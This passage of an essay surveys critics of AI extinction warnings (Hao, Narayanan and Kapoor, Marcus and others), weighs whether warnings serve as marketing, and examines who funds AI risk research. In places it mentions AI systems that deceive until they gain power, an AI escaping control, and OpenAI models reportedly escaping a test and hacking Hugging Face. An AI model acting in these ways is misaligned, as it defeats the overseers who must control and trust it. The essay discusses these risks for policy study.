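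### Hao on belief inside OpenAI

Becker, Gebru and Torres mostly work from published writings, while *Empire of AI* (2025), by the technology journalist Hao, draws on interviews with more than 260 people who worked for OpenAI or were close to it, according to Big Think. Hao had been reporting on AI since 2018 and was one of the few journalists to get inside the company, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*.

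Karen Hao said in Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman* that "quasi-religious movements" had developed in Silicon Valley around AGI. Her book compares OpenAI to a colonial empire. *Karen Hao on the Empire of AI, AGI evangelists* (Bellan, 2025) explains that OpenAI expands while promising that AGI will benefit all humanity, much as European powers extracted resources while promising to save souls.

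Fear is as useful for this purpose as hope. If AGI is coming whoever builds it, and would be disastrous in careless hands, then careful people should build it first. To do so, they need more chips, data and money than their rivals, and they should not publish their methods. OpenAI drew both conclusions in its 2018 charter, saying that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to influence how AGI affected society, and that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce what it published. Two years earlier, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and later its chief scientist, had written in an internal email that it would make sense to become less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI.

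As further evidence, Hao reports that Sutskever burned a wooden effigy at a company retreat. The effigy represented a hypothetical AGI that OpenAI had believed to be good and then discovered to be deceitful. Sutskever told his colleagues that OpenAI had a duty to destroy it. He repeated the ceremony at a later retreat.

Hao's reporting is some of the best evidence against the strong form of the sales claim, at least for OpenAI's early leaders, because people don't burn effigies in front of their colleagues to impress customers. It is also good evidence that a company can sincerely fear AGI and still end up racing to build it, keeping its work secret and treating its critics as people who don't understand what is at stake. A reader's review, I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review of 'Empire of AI'*, describes this ideology as the key to why many employees acted as they did.

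None of this is evidence of whether AGI would be dangerous. Fear that Germany would get an atomic bomb first helped drive the Manhattan Project. The German programme turned out to be far behind, so the argument for racing rested on a mistake, but the bomb was as destructive as the physicists had feared. A reader who accepts everything in *Empire of AI* could conclude either that the danger is imaginary or that the race is the most dangerous part.

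### Narayanan and Kapoor on capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give the most careful version of the exaggeration claim. Their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024) is mainly about products that don't work, such as software marketed as predicting people's behavior. Its fifth chapter discusses extinction, and a review in Jotwell traces the arguments of their later essays to that chapter. The Knight First Amendment Institute published the main essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they aren't predicting that AI will be unimportant.

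Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable indefinitely, but they dispute that capability turns into power, meaning the ability to change the world. In their view, people who worry about superintelligence see no way to keep a very capable system from becoming powerful, so they rely on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the goals can be made right but think that people can withhold power from such a system.

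#### Why they expect power to come slowly

A new AI method changes little until somebody makes it into a product and organisations rearrange their work around it. Electric generators took nearly 40 years to show up in American productivity figures, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

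Progress slows further where mistakes can do serious harm. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is of little use in a tool meant to warn doctors before they start treatment. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because they could not learn by crashing, whereas AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself superhuman chess in hours.

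Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the same process should catch a dangerous machine. They imagine telling a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would switch it off long before anybody put it in charge of something important. They accept that a cleverer system might behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending, and that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models. They call this an engineering problem and say developers can examine a model's internals, use other AI systems to look for deception, and limit what any one system can access.

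They deserve credit for making predictions that could turn out wrong. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

#### The difficulty with attackers

The argument from slow adoption works better for hospitals and factories than for people who act without permission. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything. They say their case on misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more.

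They are writing about human attackers, but an AI system trying to escape control would be in the same position. It would not need to persuade a hospital to buy it. AI companies can also put a new model to work on their own research without waiting for the rest of the economy, and Narayanan and Kapoor offer only their judgment that automation there will be gradual. The 40 years that electricity took are therefore little reassurance, and their argument depends mainly on defence.

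Here their evidence is mixed. Software has been better than unaided humans at finding security holes for years, anyone can download it, and defenders have made it one of their main tools. But they also write that early internet worms completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a while, and that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk from AI. They want governments to spend heavily on protecting them, yet admit that the American government is bad at this kind of work. A reader who agrees with them about the government could reasonably end up more worried.

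Other critics have attacked the word "normal" from opposite sides. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but critics of extinction risk often explain the fears by their appeal too, and in neither case does the explanation show that the belief is false. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, objects as a critic of AI in education who doesn't want people to accept it as normal. The word itself is part of the trouble, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, had to explain that it doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They noted that the harm done by flattering chatbots surprised most observers, whereas the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised.

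#### Why they distrust p(doom)

In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to numbers like Hubinger's. They argue that no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI for anyone to estimate the risk the way an insurer does, by counting accidents among similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they understand the physics and have seen thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable model of technology and government. Estimates of extinction by AI therefore rest only on personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

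These feelings vary widely. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters spent months trying to persuade each other about existential risks. The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on ordinary questions, put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records can't be used to identify who exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of each event, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. Using the Brier score, which penalises the squared distance between a forecast and what happens, they calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% confident that the more accurate forecaster would score better.

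That number is so enormous because the two forecasters answer different questions, and luck swamps the difference between them. Suppose instead that they answer the same questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the second forecaster never goes below a probability *g*, the number of questions needed is roughly

N ≈ 8 / g²

A floor of 1% requires about 80,000 questions, which is still far too many. A floor of 10% requires about 800, which a dedicated forecaster could manage. A track record could therefore expose someone who habitually calls remote dangers 10% likely. The more serious objection is that a good record on elections and wars couldn't show whether a person knows anything about AI.

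Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who go into AI research tend to believe already that AI can change the world, and in AI safety circles a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment. These biases are plausible, but nobody has measured them, and people who build AI for a living have good reason to lean the other way and not conclude that it will kill everyone.

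Even if estimates of the risk are unreliable, the risk may not be low. In a comment on AI Snake Oil, the newsletter where the essay appeared, Aryeh Englander asked whether uncertainty is a problem for both sides. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary either. Narayanan and Kapoor respond by preferring policies that help whichever side is right, such as protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to disclose more. They admit that this doesn't always work. Releasing powerful models openly would spread power more widely if AI is a normal technology, but could be disastrous if it isn't. A government deciding about open models therefore has to judge, at least implicitly, how likely each possibility is.

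They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could find out. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032. Further measurements settled the question, but nobody thought the astronomers should have ignored the asteroid in the meantime.

### Larson, Landgrebe and Smith on impossibility

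Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines may become extremely capable. Larson, a computer scientist, is more doubtful in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). His argument is based on abduction, the philosopher Charles Peirce's term for guessing at the best explanation. If you see a wet street, you may guess that it rained, but if the next street is dry, you may suspect a burst pipe instead. Larson argues that AI systems learn patterns from examples, that nobody knows how to program this kind of guessing, and that more examples won't teach the systems to do it. He says that nobody knows how to give machines general intelligence and that people should stop calling it inevitable, but he doesn't say it is impossible.

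Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Smith, a philosopher, do say it is impossible. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they argue that a machine with general intelligence would have to emulate the human mind. In their view, the mind depends on a complex system that constantly changes and interacts with its surroundings. Mathematicians can't model such systems well enough to predict them, and a computer can only run what mathematics can model. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no computer will ever have general intelligence.

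The claim about emulation is the weakest step, because aircraft designers never had to model a bird and chess programs beat grandmasters without thinking like them. Larson's argument has a similar gap, because training can produce abilities that nobody knew how to program, just as evolution produced abduction without any theory of it. The extinction argument also doesn't depend on machines having humanlike minds.

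### Marcus's middle position

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has long criticized AI hype but wants much stricter regulation. CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) reported that he signed the moratorium letter of March 2023 but not the extinction statement two months later. He asked why people who really believed in existential risk were working on AI.

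Two days after Coxon's announcement, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) defended Coxon against false stories about his career. Marcus thinks that at least some AI companies really fear extinction, and he finds it terrifying that they have persuaded themselves to continue. But he sees little reason to trust their judgment outside their technical work, and predicting a war between people and machines requires some knowledge of war.

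Marcus's main objection is that even if an AI had a motive and a superior intellect, someone would still have to explain how these would lead to the death of every human being. He says he has never seen a sophisticated explanation. The best attempt he knows is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He values the book as a call to take AI risk seriously but finds its account of extinction unconvincing.

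Marcus is right that killing eight billion people scattered across every continent is far harder than causing a catastrophe. Defenders of the argument often compare superintelligence to a chess champion, whose moves you can't predict but who you can be sure will beat you. But we can be sure of that because champions have a long record of beating amateurs, and there is no such record for superintelligence. A better reply is that people could survive and still permanently lose control of their future, an outcome Marcus's objection doesn't apply to. He also expects superintelligence to arrive eventually, so he and Coxon disagree partly about when.

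Marcus also makes a version of the sales claim. He thinks a decade of talk about doom has mostly made the leading AI companies richer, because venture capitalists invested billions more each time. Investment did grow, but the products also got much better, and he doesn't try to estimate how much investors would have put in without the warnings.

Even so, Marcus said in October that AI would cost lives and that letting companies police themselves was not enough, according to Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*.

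### The books and the five claims

The table compares the critics' books, the TESCREAL paper and Marcus's post. "Central" means a main argument, "secondary" means a supporting one, and a dash means the argument appears little or not at all. No author relies mainly on the donor claim or the capture claim.

| Work | Sales | Donor | Capture | Distraction | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and Hanna, *The AI Con* | Central | – | – | Central | Central |
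| Doctorow, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* | Central | – | – | Secondary | Secondary |
| Becker, *More Everything Forever* | – | Secondary: billionaires can act on these beliefs | – | Secondary | Central |
| Gebru and Torres, TESCREAL paper | – | Secondary | – | Secondary | Secondary: AGI is undefined |
| Hao, *Empire of AI* | Secondary: sincere belief justifies growth | – | Secondary | Secondary | – |
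| Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI Snake Oil* and later essays | – | – | Secondary: restrictions would concentrate the market, whatever the motive | Secondary | Central |
| Larson, *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* | – | – | – | – | Central |
| Landgrebe and Smith, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* | – | – | – | – | Central |
| Marcus, September 2026 post | Secondary: warnings attract investors | – | – | Secondary | Central, for the near term |

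## What a motive for warning can and cannot prove

AI companies may gain when people fear AI, but that doesn't show the fear is groundless. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for judging whether a belief is true by where it came from instead of by the reasons for and against it. For example, the chemist August Kekulé was right that benzene molecules are rings, although he said he got the idea from a dream about a snake seizing its own tail, and dreams are a poor guide to chemistry.

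If Ball is right that the industry imposed the extinction story, that helps explain why newspapers print it so often, but the story could still be true. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, wrote in Undark in 2023 that he thought most people who signed that year's one-sentence statement were genuinely worried, and also that "Doomsaying is great marketing". He gave a separate reason for thinking the risk low. He saw no obvious path from models that predict the next word or pixel to an AI that could form a hostile intent or defeat every attempt to contain it. Anyone can check that reason against later systems without knowing who profits from the warnings.

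Yudkowsky and Soares make the same distinction in *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, an online supplement to their book. The executives may want hype or may want to look responsible, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that neither motive is evidence about what a very intelligent machine would do. They therefore say readers should examine the technology instead of the press releases.

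A person's motive for giving a warning matters a great deal when you can't check the warning yourself. A roofer who says that your roof needs replacing will make money if you believe him. His motive hardly matters if he shows you the hole, but if you can't get up there to look, his word is all you have. Outsiders were in much the same position when Coxon reported what his colleagues said in private.

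Yudkowsky and Soares concede that incentives reveal a little about how far to trust an executive. In the same answer, they rely on testimony, citing a Nobel laureate, the most cited living scientist and hundreds of nervous researchers. This is reasonable, but critics can then fairly ask what the people cited stand to gain.

### Weighing an interested witness

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much a motive should matter. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose you start at even odds that the risk is serious, and that company insiders would warn the public with probability 0.8 if it were. Suppose also that warning pays, so that they would warn with probability 0.6 even if the risk were not serious. After hearing a warning, your probability that the risk is serious should be

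(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 57%

If insiders had nothing to gain from warning, they might raise a false alarm with probability only 0.1, and the same calculation would put the probability of danger at about 89%. The motive makes the warning much weaker evidence of danger, but doesn't make it evidence of safety.

A warning should lower your estimate only if insiders are more likely to warn when the risk is small than when it is serious. This could be true, since companies with deadly products have often hidden the danger. If AI companies did the same, the 0.8 might fall to 0.5. The table includes this case, and also shows the right conclusion if the insiders say nothing.

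| Invented case | Chance of a warning if the risk is serious | Chance of a warning if it is not | Belief after a warning | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning does not pay | 0.8 | 0.1 | 89% | 18% |
| Warning pays | 0.8 | 0.6 | 57% | 33% |
| Warning pays, and companies often hide real dangers | 0.5 | 0.6 | 45% | 56% |

Evidence that warnings are profitable lowers the probability that the danger is real, given a warning, from 89% to 57%. To lower it to 45%, a critic also needs evidence that AI companies go quiet when the danger is real.

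How much a warning should change someone's estimate also depends on where they start. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that estimates should start from zero because humanity has never gone extinct, though it grants that the past is only mild comfort. A very low starting probability might be right, but exactly zero can't be, because zero multiplied by anything is zero and no evidence could change it. Someone who starts at 1% should rise to about 1.3% after a warning that pays the person giving it, and to about 7.5% after one that doesn't.

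If ten insiders who profit from warning about AI had each reached their conclusion independently, their warnings would raise your confidence that the danger is real from 50% to 95%. The warnings count for less when the insiders are colleagues who work for the same company, own shares in it and have read the same things, because they did not reach their conclusions independently.

A witness's lack of motive doesn't make a warning reliable either. Yudkowsky and Soares mention Lina Khan, who as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission put the chance of AI killing everyone at "maybe, like, 15 percent" in 2023. Khan had no AI to sell, but she is a lawyer, and she might have given the same number whatever the true risk was. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, goes too far in discounting insiders when he argues that working in the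 industry makes people less reliable commentators. Insiders have an interest, but they also know how unreleased models behave, and his conclusion holds only if the interest outweighs the knowledge. He also says that most of their predictions have been wrong, which, if true, is better evidence because it concerns their accuracy directly.

Some insiders have risked money to speak. Alexander points to Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. He probably wasn't warning people to get rich, but he could still be mistaken, and so could a whole industry of people like him.

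### Sincere beliefs that happen to pay

The claim that extinction warnings serve as a sales pitch doesn't require anyone to be lying. Seymour (2026), in *The extinction pitch*, a reprint of his Jacobin essay, accepts that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say, and notes that such claims "haven't hurt" the companies' valuations. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, goes further, arguing that apocalyptic ideas serve the industry's "abysmal hunger for investment capital".

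These remarks don't explain how a belief could spread because it is useful, but the steps are easy to fill in. Researchers start with all sorts of views about AI. Those who think it a minor convenience, or think nobody should build it, don't found AI companies and raise billions for them. The founders are people who expect AI to be enormously powerful and possibly disastrous, and who think they had better build it themselves. Investors fund them, they hire people who agree with them, and journalists quote them because they run the biggest companies. Ten years later, the industry's leaders sincerely fear extinction without anyone having planned a campaign.

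Attention can have a similar effect. The newsletter Interconnects attributes the reaction to Coxon partly to the idea that "fear sells", but describes Coxon as totally unaware of what was about to happen. Willison (2026) summarises a reply to Coxon by the software engineer Bryan Cantrill, who recalls how his own youthful mistakes caused needless panic among less technical peers. Cantrill thinks Coxon's scenarios, such as attacks on infrastructure and extinction-level bioweapons, rest on hand-waving about the future.

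Evidence of sincerity doesn't refute this version of the sales claim, which could also raise the chance of a false alarm to 0.6 in the invented example. But the claim is incomplete, because true beliefs also attract investment. Investors who backed people expecting AI to become powerful did well partly because AI did become powerful. They get no similar feedback about extinction, since nobody loses an investment because a founder's p(doom) was too high. Investors may therefore have picked people who are good at judging what AI can do but no better than anyone else at judging whether it will kill us.

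If companies and investors select for fear, people they never selected should be less afraid. Alexander argues from a large survey that academics are just as worried, although universities may also attract people who think AI is momentous. It would also help to know when employees became worried. Selection would explain why they were already afraid when they applied. If they became afraid only after seeing unreleased models, they may have learned something from the models or picked up the fear from colleagues. The most direct test would be to show investors the same business plan with and without a paragraph about extinction and see which version they would pay more for.

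The evidence that warnings help AI companies raise money is poor. The New Republic emphasizes the $30 billion that Anthropic raised seventeen days after Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on AI's dangers. But the magazine also says that Anthropic issues such warnings regularly, and if so, almost any funding round would closely follow one. Seymour points out that the warnings haven't hurt valuations, but that would also be true if they had no effect. And Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio but isn't worried about extinction, runs a $3 billion AI company, so founders can raise a good deal of money without such warnings.

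*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found no evidence that talk of existential risk had caused more hype or investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the paper treats ChatGPT as a simpler explanation for both the money and the increased worry. That seems right for 2023. The warnings may still have contributed, especially later, but nobody has measured how much.

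### Newport's dilemma

Why would executives build AI if they sincerely think it might kill everyone? In June 2026, Newport presented this question as a dilemma in *Dear AI Companies*. He argues that if the companies believe their warnings, they must stop immediately and use every resource they have to stop the other labs, and that if they don't, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. He compares an Anthropic report about AI that improves itself beyond human control to an imaginary report from Ford, which announces that its F-150 pickup trucks may start bursting into flames but says it can do nothing while "less cautious" carmakers exist. *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*, in Current Affairs, makes the first half of Newport's argument in its title.

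The usual reply is that a company can believe in the danger and still think its rivals would be worse. Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, considers this the main reason the labs carry on. Their staff expect that if they don't build a superintelligence, Musk or the Chinese Communist Party will. To use invented numbers again, a company that put the chance of extinction at 12% if it dropped out and 10% if it stayed in could believe its own warnings and still have a reason to build. The comparison with Ford fails here because Ford's customers would be safe from F-150s if Ford stopped making them, whereas a rival's superintelligence would endanger Anthropic's customers along with everyone else.

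Smith also mentions a less noble reason. A founder who is otherwise certain to die within a few decades might accept a 25% chance of dying sooner in exchange for a 25% chance of living forever. Smith doubts this is the labs' main motive and thinks most founders care about the rest of humanity.

The reply about rivals is suspiciously convenient, since every company can give it about every other. Acting on it can also make the race worse. Seymour recalls that fear of AI was part of the justification for founding OpenAI to compete with DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. Yudkowsky and Soares say they told Altman and Musk beforehand that starting OpenAI seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. If the company in the example counts the effect of adding a competitor, it might find that staying in raises the risk from 12% to 14%.

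Newport may therefore be right that the companies are behaving badly. But his dilemma concerns their honesty and duties, and they could be reckless whether the danger is real or imaginary. Continuing to build AI also doesn't show that they disbelieve the warnings. The New Republic argues that Amodei's remedies, such as transparency laws and progressive taxes, are too modest for someone who really expects AI to be able to destabilise civilisation within a year or two. It then says that no company could stop even if it wanted to, because employees would defect, investors would sue and China would continue. If so, their failure to stop is very weak evidence of what they believe. The modest remedies are better evidence, because Anthropic could ask for strict rules on everyone without falling behind its rivals. On the other side, Smith observes that Amodei and Musk have pushed harder for a pause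 than Altman, who thinks the risk is lower.

The second half of the dilemma also assumes that fear is profitable. Smith imagines a door-to-door salesman offering a "Cursed Microwave" with a 2 to 25 percent chance of destroying the human race, and says he would call the FBI on him. He thinks the labs' real pitch is closer to a claim that their version is less likely to kill you. That is a more plausible way to make money from fear, and The New Republic makes a similar point when it calls Anthropic's claim to responsibility a "competitive moat". That pitch would give a company a reason to exaggerate the danger from its rivals' AI and play down the danger from its own.

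### Whether anything could count against the sales claim

One reader commented on Newport's post that fossil fuel companies in the 1970s knew their business was dangerous and concealed it. Another replied that AI companies seem to do the opposite, presumably also to attract investment. Both readers may be right. But if we count hiding a danger and announcing it equally as evidence of greed, then nothing a company says could count against the accusation, so what it says can't support the accusation either.

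To be consistent, if a warning changes your estimate of the risk, silence has to change it in the opposite direction. Someone who becomes more confident that AI is safe each time Anthropic warns about it would have to become less confident if Anthropic went quiet.

Supporters of the strong sales claim can avoid the problem by saying in advance what they expect, such as that warnings will become more frequent before funding rounds or sound more alarming in public than in private. Coxon reported that they sound more alarming in private, and Yudkowsky and Soares also accuse the labs of routinely downplaying the danger. Warnings in a share prospectus are poor evidence either way, because the law requires companies to disclose serious risks to investors. Serazio's weaker claim is that the warnings help sell AI whether or not anyone intends it. Evidence about intentions can't count against that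 claim, but the experiment with the two business plans could, because the claim is still about sales.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that warnings of AI doom are unfalsifiable. They complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument or single text for a critic to answer. The warnings do risk being unfalsifiable. If an AI that disobeys is dangerous and an AI that obeys is only pretending, no behaviour could be reassuring. Anyone who treats disobedience as evidence of danger has to treat obedience as some evidence of safety, though perhaps not much if a clever system could fake it.

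Barnett and colleagues published their argument on the website of Mechanize, a company whose work, critics say, will destroy the world, so they would benefit if readers stopped worrying. That is a reason to check their argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. The same goes for Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a moratorium. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* criticizes people who were unconcerned when OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. It begins by disclosing that the columnist's fiancé works at Anthropic, so readers can decide how much to discount its argument.

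Words like "denialism", or the "deniers" in Futrelle's title, also suggest that sceptics disagree because they cannot bear to face the facts. That may be true of some. But if calm disagreement and a refusal to discuss the subject both count as symptoms of denial, sceptics cannot show that they are not in denial. A reader who discounts Hubinger's word because of Anthropic's share offering should also discount LeCun's because of his $3 billion company.

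## Funding records: who paid for AI risk research and advocacy

The donor claim is easier to check than the other claims about motive, because most of the big donors publish their grants. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, has spent years collecting them. *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (Weiss-Blatt, 2026) cites $500,000 that the Future of Life Institute gave to the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit best known for campaigning against social media. Part of the money was for "messaging cohesion" among people who worry about existential risk. Weiss-Blatt thinks a few billionaires built the movement from the top down. She is mostly right about who paid for the organisations, but the records are much weaker evidence that people believe in the danger because of the donors.

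### How Weiss-Blatt counts

In her December 2023 Techdirt article *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, Weiss-Blatt counted about half a billion dollars in grants for AI risk research and advocacy since 2014. She used the funders' own websites and two public databases, OpenBook and Vipul Naik's Donation List, and left out grants for fairness, privacy, disinformation and jobs. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Smaller amounts came from three other funds: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes the money of the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn; the Future Fund of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX; and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants.

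A year later her total was $1.6 billion, but grants had not tripled in that time. About $665 million of the new total was a single gift of cryptocurrency to the Future of Life Institute, which she had not known about before. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, made the gift in 2021 from Shiba Inu coins that the coin's makers had sent him unasked. Another $780 million came from Open Philanthropy, and roughly $155 million from everyone else. An institute can keep a gift like Buterin's for decades, so adding it to other funders' grants overstates how much had been spent on research or advocacy by 2024.

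The $780 million is also a broad figure, covering everything that Open Philanthropy filed under "Global Catastrophic Risks" and under building up that field, and AI is only one of those risks. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* cites a narrower count from the forum LessWrong, which found $336 million for AI safety since 2017, or about 12% of what Open Philanthropy had given away. Estimates for a single year also depend on the definition. For 2024, Longterm Wiki lists about $50 million for technical research and $63.6 million on a somewhat wider count. The funder, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, now reports $168 million in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, because it also includes security and "fieldbuilding", meaning recruiting and training people.

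| Who counted | What the count includes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Techdirt, December 2023 | Grants from effective altruist funders since 2014 | About $500 million |
| Weiss-Blatt, December 2024 | Similar grants, plus the gift of cryptocurrency | $1.6 billion |
| LessWrong recount, in Longterm Wiki | Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants since 2017 | $336 million |
| Coefficient Giving | Its own AI safety grants in 2024 and 2025 | $519 million |
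| Coefficient Giving | Its own AI safety grants expected in 2026 | Over $1 billion |

The argument over past totals will soon matter less, because Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety in August 2026, slightly more than it committed in all of 2025.

### What the money paid for

The early gifts were small. Peter Thiel, the PayPal co-founder, began giving to Yudkowsky's institute in 2006 and eventually gave more than $1 million. Tallinn helped found a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge in 2012. Musk gave the new Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, and Open Philanthropy added $1.2 million that August, according to Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction*. Open Philanthropy made AI a priority in 2016 and began funding university centres, giving $5.6 million to Russell's group at Berkeley and later $55 million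 to a centre on technology and security at Georgetown. Longterm Wiki reports that Tallinn has now given an estimated $150 million or more. FTX's Future Fund lasted less than a year before the exchange collapsed in November 2022, and a court later sent Bankman-Fried to prison for fraud.

Weiss-Blatt found that Open Philanthropy provided over 90% of the Center for AI Safety's funding, which largely answers Kantrowitz's complaint that the Center's funding was opaque. The Center published the one-sentence 2023 statement, and Moskovitz, whose money funds Open Philanthropy, signed it. His money helped pay the people who organised the statement and collected the signatures, but there is no sign that it was used to pay Hinton or McKibben to agree.

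Some YouTube viewers came across the extinction argument partly because donors had paid for the videos that presented it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that one advocacy group's own YouTube videos drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. Open Philanthropy gave $7.5 million to Kurzgesagt, a popular science channel, and $4.3 million to Rational Animations, another YouTube channel that covers AI risk.

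Most of the biggest recent grants are for research. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be working against their users, is getting more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, is getting $68 million over three. Luke Muehlhauser, who works for Coefficient Giving and posts as lukeprog, argued that most concrete progress comes from dozens of people working behind the scenes rather than from "splashy public communications". He has an interest in saying so, but the grants fit his description. They don't rule out donor influence on opinion, since people trained with donors' money may later advise ministers or talk to reporters.

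Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, concedes much of the claim about donors. Ben Smith (2026) asked him in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* whether groups like Redwood would exist without philanthropy, and Berger replied that they clearly would not.

### Fellows in Congress and in newsrooms

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarises the findings in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three main allies on AI legislation of Chuck Schumer, who was leading the Senate's work on AI rules, each had a fellow working on AI or a related issue. So did Richard Blumenthal, who was planning licences for AI and whose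 fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked for the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and for two congressional committees involved in writing AI rules. A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay such fellows' salaries.

Critics told Politico that the fellows would steer Congress towards long-term dangers and away from rules that would restrict companies immediately. This is a version of the distraction claim. The placements show that the donors had access to the relevant offices, but it is harder to tell whether the fellows changed anything. Nobody seems to have compared the bills proposed by senators who had a fellow with those proposed by similar senators who didn't, which would help answer this.

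The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Horizon started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy and got $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. It has placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. Horizon says that it takes no policy positions and doesn't screen applicants for their views, and some fellows have published essays against the apocalyptic arguments. But Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, calls the arrangement a conflict of interest. He has a point even if every fellow is scrupulous, because a senator shouldn't have an AI adviser whose salary depends on someone who wants particular AI laws.

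Donors also fund journalists. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places reporters at outlets such as Bloomberg, TIME, the Guardian and NBC News and covers their salaries. It had seven fellows in 2024 and 16 in 2025. Its donors include Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed the 2025 fellows' work and found many stories that suited the donors.

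The fellows wrote mostly about present harms, which is surprising if the donors aimed to spread fear of extinction. Their topics included deepfakes, cheating, bigotry in AI models, leaks of sensitive data, the energy use of data centers, and chatbots that might encourage self-harm or eating disorders. Some wrote about models that mislead their users, which is closer to the extinction argument. Tarbell says that its donors have no say over the stories. If that's true, the topics show what reporters choose to cover when someone pays them to cover AI. If it isn't, the donors were paying for coverage of the same problems that, according to the distraction claim, they draw attention away from.

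### Sacks's "Doomer Industrial Complex"

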